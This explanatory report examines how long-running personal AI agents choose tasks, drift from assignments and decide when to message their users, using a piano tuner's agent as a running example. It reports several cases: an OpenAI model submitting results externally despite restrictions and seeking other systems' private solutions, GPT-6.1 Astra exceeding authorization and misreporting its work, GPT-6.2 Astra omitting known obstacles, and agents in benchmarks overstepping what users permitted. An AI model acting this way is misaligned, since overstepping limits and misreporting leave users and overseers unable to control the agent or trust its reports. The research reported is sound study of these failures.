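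These agents kept busy building towers, climbing, bowling the rock at cubes, and testing how far a block flies when thrown in mid-jump. All thirteen started from the same position with the same files but went on to do different things. Agent 12 was the most unusual. It drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Each time it woke, it reviewed its list of past figures and chose one that wasn't there. Its notes also recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless and "Climbing is a dead end", although most of the other agents climbed by jumping. Agent 12 did not step onto a raised platform in thirty hours.

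The instructions included a persona file that called the agent curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The range was much narrower for five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, all with the persona file restored. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time tidying their files or resting. Each of these two models came with its own coding software, though, so the software may partly explain the differences.

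The contrast with the municipal folders is hard to attribute to one cause, because the models were stronger, the island encouraged play, and agents that stopped were nudged to continue. Most personal agents are free to stop, and one asked for a single useful finding by morning while its user sleeps has none of the island's toys.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. An organizer normally sets the week's goal, but every few months the agents may choose their own. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes one such week in late August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 played the puzzle game 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a newsletter and Gemini 2.5 Pro documented supposed faults in the platform.

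The next free week began on 6 October 2025. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reproduces its two conditions: the agents were to avoid making documents or spreadsheets and to stop reporting bugs, because they had been doing a lot of both. Four of the six models from the Vienna experiment took part. o3 and GPT-5 again chose projects, with o3 building a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day and GPT-5 archiving AI research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to build a news tool. Opus 4.1, which had reflected on its own nature in every Vienna run, spent the first two days comparing online learning platforms. On the third day it went back to writing documents despite the first condition, and produced an AI ethics framework and a history of the village.

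AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) covers a week in December when the organizer suggested clearing the email inbox as a side task. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made this their main task and built elaborate systems for tracking contacts. Claude Opus 4.5 corresponded with people about AI consciousness. Two Gemini models went back to cataloging faults, and their work included an "Atlas of Friction". They dropped the project after the organizer wrote that most of the faults were their own misclicks. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a guide that listed "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." among its laws.

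In February 2026, the agents in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) had a week to choose their own tasks, and a large share of them picked subjects they had just been reading about. They had just finished arranging a park cleanup, and the message that opened the week also announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 293 days of service. The agents then produced a time capsule of the village, an operations handbook and a timeline that grew to 487 events. Claude Opus 4.6 made a toolkit for organizing cleanups, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a framework for community action.

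These weeks are more useful as illustrations than as measurements. The agents read each other's messages, so the ten that worked on village history may have picked up the idea from one another. The accounts are also summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the one for October names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the star of the first day. AI Digest warns that the summaries may contain inaccuracies.

### What fills an open instruction

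If Carol asks her agent to look into anything it likes, the model still has to choose a specific subject, and the details have to come from something other than her request. If she had asked about piano insurance, her request would have determined most of what the model wrote.

Models choose some tasks out of habit, meaning that training has made those tasks likely. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and a Celsius converter. Nobody needed these programs, but they are standard exercises in programming tutorials, which must be very common in the training data.

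*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues this point more generally, without an experiment. It says a curious agent would predict how its surroundings will respond, correct its predictions as it goes, choose the actions it expects to learn most from, and keep what it learns after the conversation ends. According to the paper, few current agents do this in a meaningful sense, and their behavior varies because they choose each word partly at random. The island agents that tested how thrown blocks fly come closer to curiosity than most, though they sometimes recorded a wrong explanation as fact.

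Other details, such as the village's February projects and agent 12's sailboats, come from recent notes and messages. Nachkov and colleagues saw a cruder form of the same dependence. When their agent didn't record a completed task, it proposed that task again in the next run. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent complied once, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

The third source is the model's guess about the user. Carol's standing instruction is to do something that would help her, so the model has to infer what a self-employed piano tuner needs. It may infer well and look up insurance, or it may wrongly conclude from three remarks about her back that she wants exercises. Users can take a good guess as a sign of care. This source matters most for a personal agent, but the evidence for it is the weakest because the island had no user, the municipal agents had no particular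 person to please, and in Vienna there was only the operator.

In Carol's real data, the three are hard to separate. Suppose the agent reports one morning on how dry winters crack soundboards. The report would read the same whether the agent guessed that a tuner would want to know, followed a newsletter that arrived the day before, or fell back on a subject that the model offers anyone who mentions a piano.

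### A swap test

An experiment could separate the effects of the model, the user profile and the recent history by copying Carol's agent at a single moment and changing one of the three in each copy. The standing instruction, the tools and the date would stay the same.

The profiles and histories have to be independent of each other, but Carol's actual messages often mention pianos. The profiles could instead be a piano tuner, a night nurse and a retired teacher, and the histories could be two weeks of messages that any of them might have written, about a leaking roof, a trip to Portugal or a sister's wedding. Three profiles, three histories and three models make 27 combinations, and 20 runs of each would give 540 morning reports. People who don't know which combination produced a report would then sort the reports by topic.

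The analysis compares pairs of reports. Let *a*₀ be the share of pairs on the same topic when the two runs have different models, profiles and histories, and *a*ₕ the share when only the history is the same. The effect of recent history is *a*ₕ − *a*₀, and the effects of the model and the profile are calculated the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the topics match in 8% of pairs with nothing in common, 12% with only the model in common, 20% with only the profile and 45% with only the history. History would then add 37 points, the profile 12 and the model 4, so the nurse and the tuner would both get reports mostly about roofs.

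A few refinements would help:

- Runs with a blank profile and a blank history would show what the model does from habit alone.
- The sorters should record the form of each report as well as its topic. After the park cleanup, one village model wrote a toolkit and another a framework, so the topic may come from history and the form from the model.
- Changing one detail in a profile, such as the tuner's age from 34 to 68, would show how far the model relies on stereotypes. A sudden interest in pensions would be a bad sign.
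- Each copy should make only one choice. Otherwise tonight's topic goes into the notes and becomes part of tomorrow's history, as happened with agent 12.
- At least two wordings of the instruction are necessary, given how much paraphrases moved the rates in the municipal folders.

Experiments like these are fairly inexpensive. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about five cents per run, and at that rate 540 runs would cost $27. Having a strong model search the web for an hour would cost much more, but Cloos and colleagues spent only about $8,000 on everything in their paper. Between them, the two teams varied the model, the surroundings, the wording and the persona, but neither swapped the user profile.

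What Carol should do about a run of useless reports depends on what most influences the agent's choice of topic. If it's her profile, she should correct what the agent has stored about her. If it's recent history, mentioning her insurance to the agent the evening before may be enough. If it's the model, her nightly topics could change the next time the company replaces it, even if the agent's notes about her stay the same.

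## How does a long-running agent drift from its assigned task?

An agent that picks its own subject can pick badly, but it has no assigned task to drift from. Carol's agent has one. Its 7 a.m. briefing should list the day's appointments with their addresses and any unread messages from clients. Suppose that one April morning it leaves out an unread email from Mrs Ortega, a client. The agent may have drifted, but Carol can't tell from a single omission.

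### Four reasons a briefing can change

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, judge goal drift by an agent's behavior and make no claim about the model's internal workings. With a personal agent, it also matters whether the user chose the change, because users are free to change what they want.

| | What happened | Sign in Carol's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The content moved away from the assignment over weeks, and Carol never asked for that | In January eight of ten items concern appointments or clients. By April only four do, and the rest are marketing ideas |
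| Scope violation | The agent did something Carol hadn't authorized | An item reports an action: "I moved Mr Hale to Thursday" |
| Plain error | The agent attempted the assigned task and got it wrong | Mr Hale appears at 11:00 but the calendar has 10:00. The days before and after are correct |
| Legitimate change | Carol changed her mind and told the agent | New content starts the morning after a request that she can find in her messages |

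To see drift, Carol has to compare briefings from several weeks. Drift moves the briefings in one direction, while errors are usually scattered. An error can repeat, for example if the agent misreads the same time zone every day, but it is no worse in April than in January. A scope violation, unlike drift, can happen on the first morning.

Some cases fall between these categories. Carol may read the marketing ideas and act on one or two without ever saying whether she wants them. This is still drift, even if she doesn't mind it, because she hasn't made a decision. An agent can also keep following its assignment after the assignment is out of date. If Carol gives up tuning for restoration work and forgets to update her instructions, the agent will go on listing tuning clients.

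### How drift builds up

Carol's instruction is about thirty words long. After weeks of conversation, many thousands of words of email, notes and search results follow it. These also influence what the model writes next, so the instruction has less effect. This affects a heartbeat in an ongoing conversation more than a briefing that starts in a fresh context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this skill helped a model keep to its instructions for longer.

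Summaries can lose an instruction altogether. When an ongoing conversation fills the context window, OpenClaw compresses the older part into a summary. Suppose Carol writes in March, "Always list complaints, even ones I've already opened," and the summary includes only that she wants a complete briefing. OpenClaw bases the next summary on that one, so the rule about complaints is gone. Her scheduled prompt is safer because the software inserts the original wording every morning. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They logged every compression because it might suddenly change an agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to the settings they were testing.

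The agent may also imitate its own earlier work, because a language model tends to follow examples in the text it receives. If Monday's notes describe a briefing that ended with a marketing tip, Tuesday's run has one example to follow, and Friday's may have four. Agent 12 on the simulated island followed this pattern as its list of drawings grew.

User feedback can add to the drift. Carol writes "great idea!" under a clever tip, but she never thanks the agent for a correct address. If the agent saves her praise as a preference, it will write more tips, even though what she enjoys reading is a poor guide to what she would miss.

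An agent can keep pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone. Carol asks the agent to fill her quiet weeks in February, and it starts by compiling a list of past clients. The list only helps if somebody contacts the clients. But if the agent writes "continue client list" in its notes without the reason, it may still be adding names in June. Arike and colleagues call it intrinsification when an AI system adopts a means as a permanent goal.

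Finally, the agent may edit its own instructions, as OpenClaw's agents can. If it saved a bad lesson in AGENTS.md, such as "Carol prefers short briefings", it would give that lesson the same weight as Carol's own words on its next run. When Wilson and colleagues changed only SOUL.md, the personality file, the average length of an agent's posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words. They had deliberately written extreme personalities, so the result shows how strongly the file affects an agent's behavior, but not how much an agent would change the file itself. They did not let their agents edit SOUL.md because of earlier reports of personality drift and hostile behavior after agents had done so.

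These causes can reinforce one another. An agent may include a tip by accident, copy it as an example, receive praise for it and then write it down as a rule. The controlled experiments mostly concern imitation, subgoals and distance from the instruction. They don't isolate the effects of summaries, praise or self-editing, so the case for those three relies more on how the software works.

### A fund manager under pressure

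Arike and colleagues had models manage a stock portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Each step represented a quarter of trading, in which the model received new prices and could buy or sell stocks with its tools. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The researchers built the simulation so that no stock served both goals.

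The pressure on the model came from the messages it read. News articles described rivals doing better, investors and employees complained about the fund's direction, and other messages asked distracting technical questions. Once the model had started buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

The drift score compares the share of the budget that went into the right stocks with and without pressure:

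drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If a model puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and if the share rises under pressure, the score is 0.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four drifted over 30 steps. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the competing one, nearly eliminated drift under pressure.

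With the plain profit prompt, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did worse, scoring above 0.9 against 0.5 to 0.6 for the other two. Their training may have made them more inclined to favor low emissions. But a model wrote the pressure messages, and the ones against profit may have been more persuasive. The researchers also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty that developers train into models. For example, an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand.

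Arike and colleagues tested whether a subgoal could replace the assigned goal. They told the models to pursue profit first, as a step toward the emissions goal, and to switch back once the fund met a set target. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers then scored the next ten steps for drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks that it should have sold.

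The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost perfectly, but it kept more of the old stocks the longer the profit phase had lasted. Carol's agent would make the same mistake if it kept a section on filling quiet weeks after her diary was full. She would probably notice a strange new section sooner than an old one that should have been removed.

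To look for causes, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Apart from Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than before, so distance from the instruction alone explains little of it. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier turns.

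The researchers call this evidence for imitation only suggestive, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copies nonsense also gets a high drift score because it can't operate its trading tools, even though it isn't pursuing a rival goal. That is closer to a breakdown than to the kind of drift that would slowly turn Carol's briefing into a marketing newsletter.

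### Newer models can inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Every newer model showed zero or almost zero drift over 30 steps. The researchers had also made the prompt more explicit, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under it, so the new wording can't explain the whole improvement.

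The newer models did much worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted, then another model ran it for ten steps with that history in its context. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini usually made the drift worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually recognized the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

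In a harder handover, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step subgoal and ten further steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within its own ten steps. The other models generally put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the ones already held.

In the 2025 experiments, a model's stated goal was a fair guide to whether it had drifted. GPT-4o mini named a misaligned goal in most of its runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But many of the newer models could state the right goal and still failed to act on it. So if Carol asks her agent what the briefing is for, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the agent is still on task.

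Her agent goes through a handover every day, because Tuesday's run starts from Monday's notes. It goes through a larger one when the company replaces the model. Daily notes are much shorter than the full trading history in the experiment, so the next run has less to imitate. They may also contain fewer clues that something went wrong. Menon and colleagues didn't test short notes, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

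One of their tests applies to legitimate changes of instructions. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first. So if Carol edits her standing instructions partway through a long conversation, she might keep getting the old briefing.

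How often a model followed its system prompt was a poor predictor of drift. When the system prompt and a later user message gave opposite goals, Qwen3 usually followed the system prompt, yet it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user but recovered better in several of the other tests. A personal agent's system prompt and later messages may come from the same person, and the later message is often what that person wants.

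Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of patient pairs that the agent ordered against its instruction. Most newer models kept to the rule, and they recovered from a bad handover more easily than in the trading simulation, though each test had only five runs. The score measures only whether an agent followed its instruction, and many people would prefer an agent that broke this one.

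### Instructions that clash with a model's values

In Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, software-writing agents each handled twelve requests in a row under a rule in an AGENTS.md file, the same type of file that holds OpenClaw's standing instructions. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. In some runs, the code included comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a warning about outside regulators. The researchers measured violations by searching the finished code for lines that indicated the rule had been broken, and ran each combination ten times.

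Under pressure to favor security, GPT-5 mini gradually abandoned the rule to skip the check. An AI judge found no deliberate violations at the start, but by the ninth request it found them in every run. Pressure to favor speed over security had little effect. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted mostly when a rule went against security or privacy. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke its rule to anonymize exported records when comments argued that the data would be more useful with personal details left in.

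This could happen to Carol even if nobody attacks her agent. Suppose she asks it to include clients' alarm codes in her briefing so that she can let herself in while they are at work. After a month of reading newsletters about data breaches, the agent might start leaving the codes out, and she would find out when she arrived at a client's home.

This experiment also shows how ordinary error can resemble drift. One rule asked the agent to write test passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke it increasingly often even when no comments argued against it. The AI judge didn't find matching signs of planned violations, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the models were just failing to follow the rule. If the researchers had counted only broken rules, they would have recorded both kinds of failure as drift.

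The study tests three models on three pairs of values in small invented codebases, with rules designed to force a yes-or-no choice. Its twelve requests come in one continuous session, and the trading runs are continuous too. Carol's agent will have hundreds of short sessions over several months, with notes in between, and most of the pressure on it will be accidental.

### Failing at a job without abandoning it

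Longer simulations exist, but their failures are harder to interpret. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine for more than 20 million tokens, roughly 200 times the length of the longest trading runs. According to a summary by Menon and colleagues, models varied considerably, and even capable ones could fail catastrophically.

An agent's business can fail even if the agent never drifted from its goal, so classifying the failure requires looking at what the agent was doing before the money ran out. Arike and colleagues noted in 2025 that no one had yet studied how goal drift affects performance in long tasks of this kind.

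Suppose an agent running a vending machine orders potato chips, assumes they have arrived a day early and tries to sell from an empty machine. This is incompetence, because the agent is still trying to make money. If it instead gets into a dispute about a late delivery, writes to the supplier every day for three weeks and stops restocking, it has drifted, because the dispute began as a way to protect profits and then replaced them as the aim. Giving a discount to every customer who asks could be either. The agent may have miscalculated what the discounts cost, or it may have switched from trying to make money to trying to please customers.

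A clear reminder of the goal can help to distinguish drift from incompetence. It should improve an agent that has drifted, but it won't help an incompetent one keep track of deliveries. The test is imperfect because a reminder can also clear up a misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini, for instance, followed the trading goal consistently after a handover only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. With the vaguer wording, it may have misunderstood the goal rather than drifted from it.

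### Two models that OpenAI held back

The internal model that OpenAI described in July 2026 could work alone for very long periods, and the company was trying it out in limited, monitored use. In one test, the model was instructed to post results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public website. The model submitted its results to the website despite restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve.

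These were scope violations more than drift, because the model was still working on its assigned problem and overstepped in order to finish. In both the Slack case and the coding experiment, though, the agent followed text it came across during the work instead of its original instruction. For Carol, the equivalent might be a client's email asking the agent to confirm a booking when she has told it only to report.

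OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs, and began to monitor whole runs as well as single actions before restoring limited access. The company reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when it replayed a small set of past cases, and that it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since. It published no figures for either claim.

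A related weakness led OpenAI in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them, and it sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it reported its work to users, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

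OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a company-designed test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet the version after Astra did worse at staying within scope in OpenAI's internal tests, so a new model is not guaranteed to improve on the last. If a company did release a worse one, Carol's agent could start overstepping overnight, even though its instructions and notes hadn't changed.

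OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the company's safety documentation, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. If an agent running on this model couldn't open Carol's inbox before sending her morning briefing, it might list her appointments without mentioning the problem, and she would assume that no clients had written.

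### Ninety mornings at 99%

A small daily risk adds up if nobody corrects the agent. Suppose that, as long as Carol's briefing has kept to its assignment so far, it does so again the next morning with probability 0.99. Suppose also that once it strays, it never comes back by itself. The chance that it is still on task after *n* days is then 0.99ⁿ:

| Days | Chance of still being on task |
|---|---|
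| 7 | 93% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 90 | 40% |

Over the 90 days, Carol could expect about 59 briefings that stick to the assignment.

If the agent returns to Carol's original text every seven days, and this removes any deviation, the chance of being on task starts at 99% each week and falls to 93% by the last day. Carol could then expect between 86 and 87 good briefings. The chance of at least one deviation in 90 days is still 60%, but no deviation lasts longer than a week.

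The calculation assumes that an agent still on task has a 1% risk of drifting each day, whatever has happened before. Accumulated pressure would break this assumption. In the coding experiment, violations tended to become more common as the requests went on. If Carol's daily risk were 1% in the first month, 2% in the second and 3% in the third, the chance of still being on task after 90 days would be only 16%.

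When some agents are more prone to drift than others, more of them stay on task than the average initial risk would suggest. Suppose half of all agents never drift and the other half have a 2% risk each day. The average risk on the first day is 1%, but 58% of agents would still be on task after 90 days, compared with 40% if every agent had a 1% daily risk. A shared cause can also make many agents fail at once, such as a company replacing the model they all run on.

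Deviations don't always persist. GPT-5.1 returned to the right goal even after taking over from a drifting model, and Carol might complain about the marketing ideas in the second week, which could bring her agent back to its task. But the weekly reset works only if her original standing instructions still exist. If the agent has been editing them, it will reread its own latest version every Monday and continue from there.

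## When should the agent contact its user, and can its briefings be trusted?

An agent can keep to its assignment for months and still write to its user at the wrong times. Suppose Carol has asked her agent to tell her about client emails that can't wait. While she is at Mr Hale's piano, the school she is due to visit that afternoon asks whether she could come half an hour earlier. The agent would interrupt her for nothing if it wrote to her and she couldn't change her plans, but if it stays quiet, she may arrive to find the music room in use.

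### A price for interruptions

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for when software should act, ask the user or do nothing. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that worked alongside Outlook email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It used this estimate to choose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

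Horvitz compares four outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the help or doesn't. The program should act when the average value of acting, weighted by probability, is higher than that of doing nothing. The comparison comes down to three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that Carol would want the message.
- *B* is the benefit of sending it if she does, compared with staying silent.
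- *C* is the cost of sending it if she doesn't.

Contact is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pB* > *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the agent should write when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a useful message saves Carol 10 minutes and a useless one wastes 2, a message is worth sending when its probability of being useful is above 2/12, or one in six. At exactly that probability, five of every six messages would be useless, and the 10 minutes they waste would equal the 10 minutes the sixth saves.

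The threshold depends on the situation. It rises to 50% if an interruption in the middle of a tuning would set Carol back 10 minutes, and falls to about 3% if the message takes 2 minutes to read and could save her an hour's drive. Horvitz notes that deep concentration on another task should raise the threshold, and that being in a hurry can lower it.

*B* must be the benefit of Carol hearing now rather than the next time she would look. The concert hall's request to tune its piano before five is useless by evening, but a guild newsletter is just as useful the next day, so its *B* is about zero. The threshold for the newsletter is therefore about 100%, and the agent should leave it for the morning.

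The agent can also ask before acting. Suppose it could move the school visit itself. Moving it without asking saves Carol 10 minutes if she wants it moved, but she loses 30 minutes to phone calls if she doesn't. If the agent asks first, she needs 2 minutes to reply, so she saves 8 minutes if she wants the visit moved and loses 2 if she doesn't. Asking is therefore better than staying silent when the probability that she wants it moved is above 20%, and acting without asking is better than asking only above 93%. Most real cases fall between these thresholds, so the agent should ask.

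LookOut compared a score from a text classifier, which its developers had trained on about 1,000 messages, with thresholds that users could set. OpenClaw's template instead uses words such as "important" and "urgent", so the model applies a threshold that neither Carol nor the developer has chosen. Some researchers have gone back to explicit thresholds. The system in *PRISM* (2026) compares its confidence that the user will accept help with a threshold that depends on how much the user seems to need it and how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed chance. In the paper's tests, it raised fewer false alarms than simpler methods while catching the same share of real needs.

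The rule also treats each message separately, although a tenth useless message in one day probably does more harm than the first. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns of alert fatigue, in which users who get too many false alarms start to ignore the alerts or switch them off. Carol could then miss the alert about the concert hall.

### What a briefing leaves out

A briefing partly solves the problem by collecting updates into one message that arrives when Carol expects it, but the agent still has to choose what to include. Suppose 120 new emails, calendar changes and news items arrive each day, and 6 of them matter to her. If the agent catches 90% of those 6 and wrongly lists 5% of the other 114, its briefing contains about 5.4 items that matter and 5.7 that don't. About half of what Carol reads is irrelevant because unimportant items far outnumber important ones. The agent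 also misses 0.6 important items a day, or three in a five-day week.

Her developer could make the agent stricter:

| | Original briefing | Stricter briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Important items caught | 90% | 80% |
| Unimportant items wrongly listed | 5% | 1% |
| Items listed per day | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| Share of the list that is irrelevant | 51% | 19% |
| Important items missed in five days | 3 | 6 |

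Carol would probably prefer the stricter briefing because it is half as long and four-fifths of it is useful. She has no direct way to notice that it misses twice as much. She can see each false alarm on the screen, but the omissions are among the items she isn't shown. The original briefing left out 109 items, and only about one in 180 of those matters. If she checked twenty of them one morning, she would find a missed item about one time in ten. To be sure of finding every omission, she would have to read them all, which is the work the briefing is meant to save her.

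Yet if catching an important item saves Carol 10 minutes and skimming an irrelevant one takes 15 seconds, the original briefing saves her about 5 minutes more a day overall. With those figures, an item belongs in the briefing if it has more than about a 2% chance of mattering, far below the one-in-six chance that would justify an interruption. A good briefing should therefore contain quite a lot that Carol doesn't need.

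The F1 score, a common way of scoring such systems, would favor the wrong briefing. It combines precision (the share of listed items that matter) and recall (the share of important items that the agent lists) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The original briefing scores 63% and the stricter one 80%, because F1 doesn't account for how much harm an omission does compared with a false alarm. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly argues that F1, content quality and the rate at which users accept suggestions are each insufficient alone to show how useful a system is in practice.

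### Tests of unprompted help

Researchers have to decide what counts as a correct unprompted action before they can score one. Tang and colleagues used records of more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. They count an agent as right if it offers help at a moment when the person actually turned to an AI tool. This makes the test realistic, but an agent gets no credit for raising something the person didn't know about, such as Carol's lapsing insurance.

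Other teams built artificial settings in which they could define the need themselves:

- Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, had agents watch a simulated phone user and propose tasks.
- Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, gave agents an Android phone and a log of its owner's habits.
- Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, ran scenarios lasting seven to ten simulated days, some with opportunities that had already passed or needed no help.
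- Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, had 20 people judge 8,000 responses by ten models, including responses in which the agent did nothing.

| Study | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nathani and colleagues | The simulated user's goal is met by the end, with the agent's help | 42% (Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Chen and colleagues | The agent acts, asks or stays silent as the user's routine requires, and stops if refused | 84% of easy tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 66% of hard ones (Qwen3.5-9B) |
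| Oh and colleagues | The agent goes as far as the user wants: preparing, suggesting or acting | 52% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Pei and colleagues | A human judge accepts the evidence, timing and extent of the help, or the decision to do nothing | 73% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The scores measure different things, so the difference between 42% and 73% doesn't mean that models improved by 31 points. But none is high enough for Carol to leave the agent unsupervised. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was also inconsistent across repeated runs. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61% of Nathani and colleagues' tasks, but all four times on only 18%.

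Most of the mistakes involve doing too much. Pei and colleagues found that 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went beyond what the user had authorized. In one scenario, the user had permitted a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 had read this restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small number of failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on unprompted tasks. Of these, 60% (about a dozen) were interventions that nobody needed, and 20% (four) were cases of wrongly staying passive.

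A model that acts more often can do better or worse overall. Pei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 identical moments, and Pro stepped in far more often. It gained 6 percentage points from interventions that the judges accepted, but lost 21 points by acting when the judges would have accepted silence. The larger of two Qwen models also stepped in more often than the smaller one, but it scored better because the smaller one had been failing to help.

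In Chen and colleagues' test, the best model at staying silent did so in 74% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, Carol's agent would send her about 12 needless messages over 46 uneventful heartbeats a day. Her real rate should be lower, because the researchers picked situations that might prompt an agent to act, whereas at most heartbeats the agent finds nothing at all. But even a small error rate becomes a nuisance with 48 heartbeats a day.

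In Pei and colleagues' data, the judges accepted 59% of reminders when the agent had first read a relevant file or record and 41% when it hadn't. The gap shrank to about 9 points when the researchers compared responses at the same moment and allowed for differences between models. The remaining gap doesn't prove that reading caused the higher acceptance. Nathani and colleagues noticed that simulated users often ignored a proposal based on an email and went to read the email first, because the agent could read the whole email while they had seen only a short notification. In those cases the agent may have proposed the right task a few minutes too early.

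Three of the four studies score most behavior with software, including AI judges, and their simulated users are models too. Oh and colleagues found that AI judges rated agents as highly trustworthy even when the agents had overstepped the user's wishes. Tang and colleagues also had a model decide when a person would turn to AI. Its choices were spread fairly evenly over time, while real people's came in bursts. The human verdicts in Pei and colleagues' study are stronger evidence on these points, but the judges had similar backgrounds, and only one of them judged each response. They also judged each moment separately, so their verdicts don't reflect the experience of using the same agent for a week.

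### Claude Duet's judgment about urgency

Anthropic presents judgment as Claude Duet's main attraction but concedes that the agent can misjudge urgency. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, the company said it was still testing Duet's judgment about when to message and would adjust it using testers' feedback.

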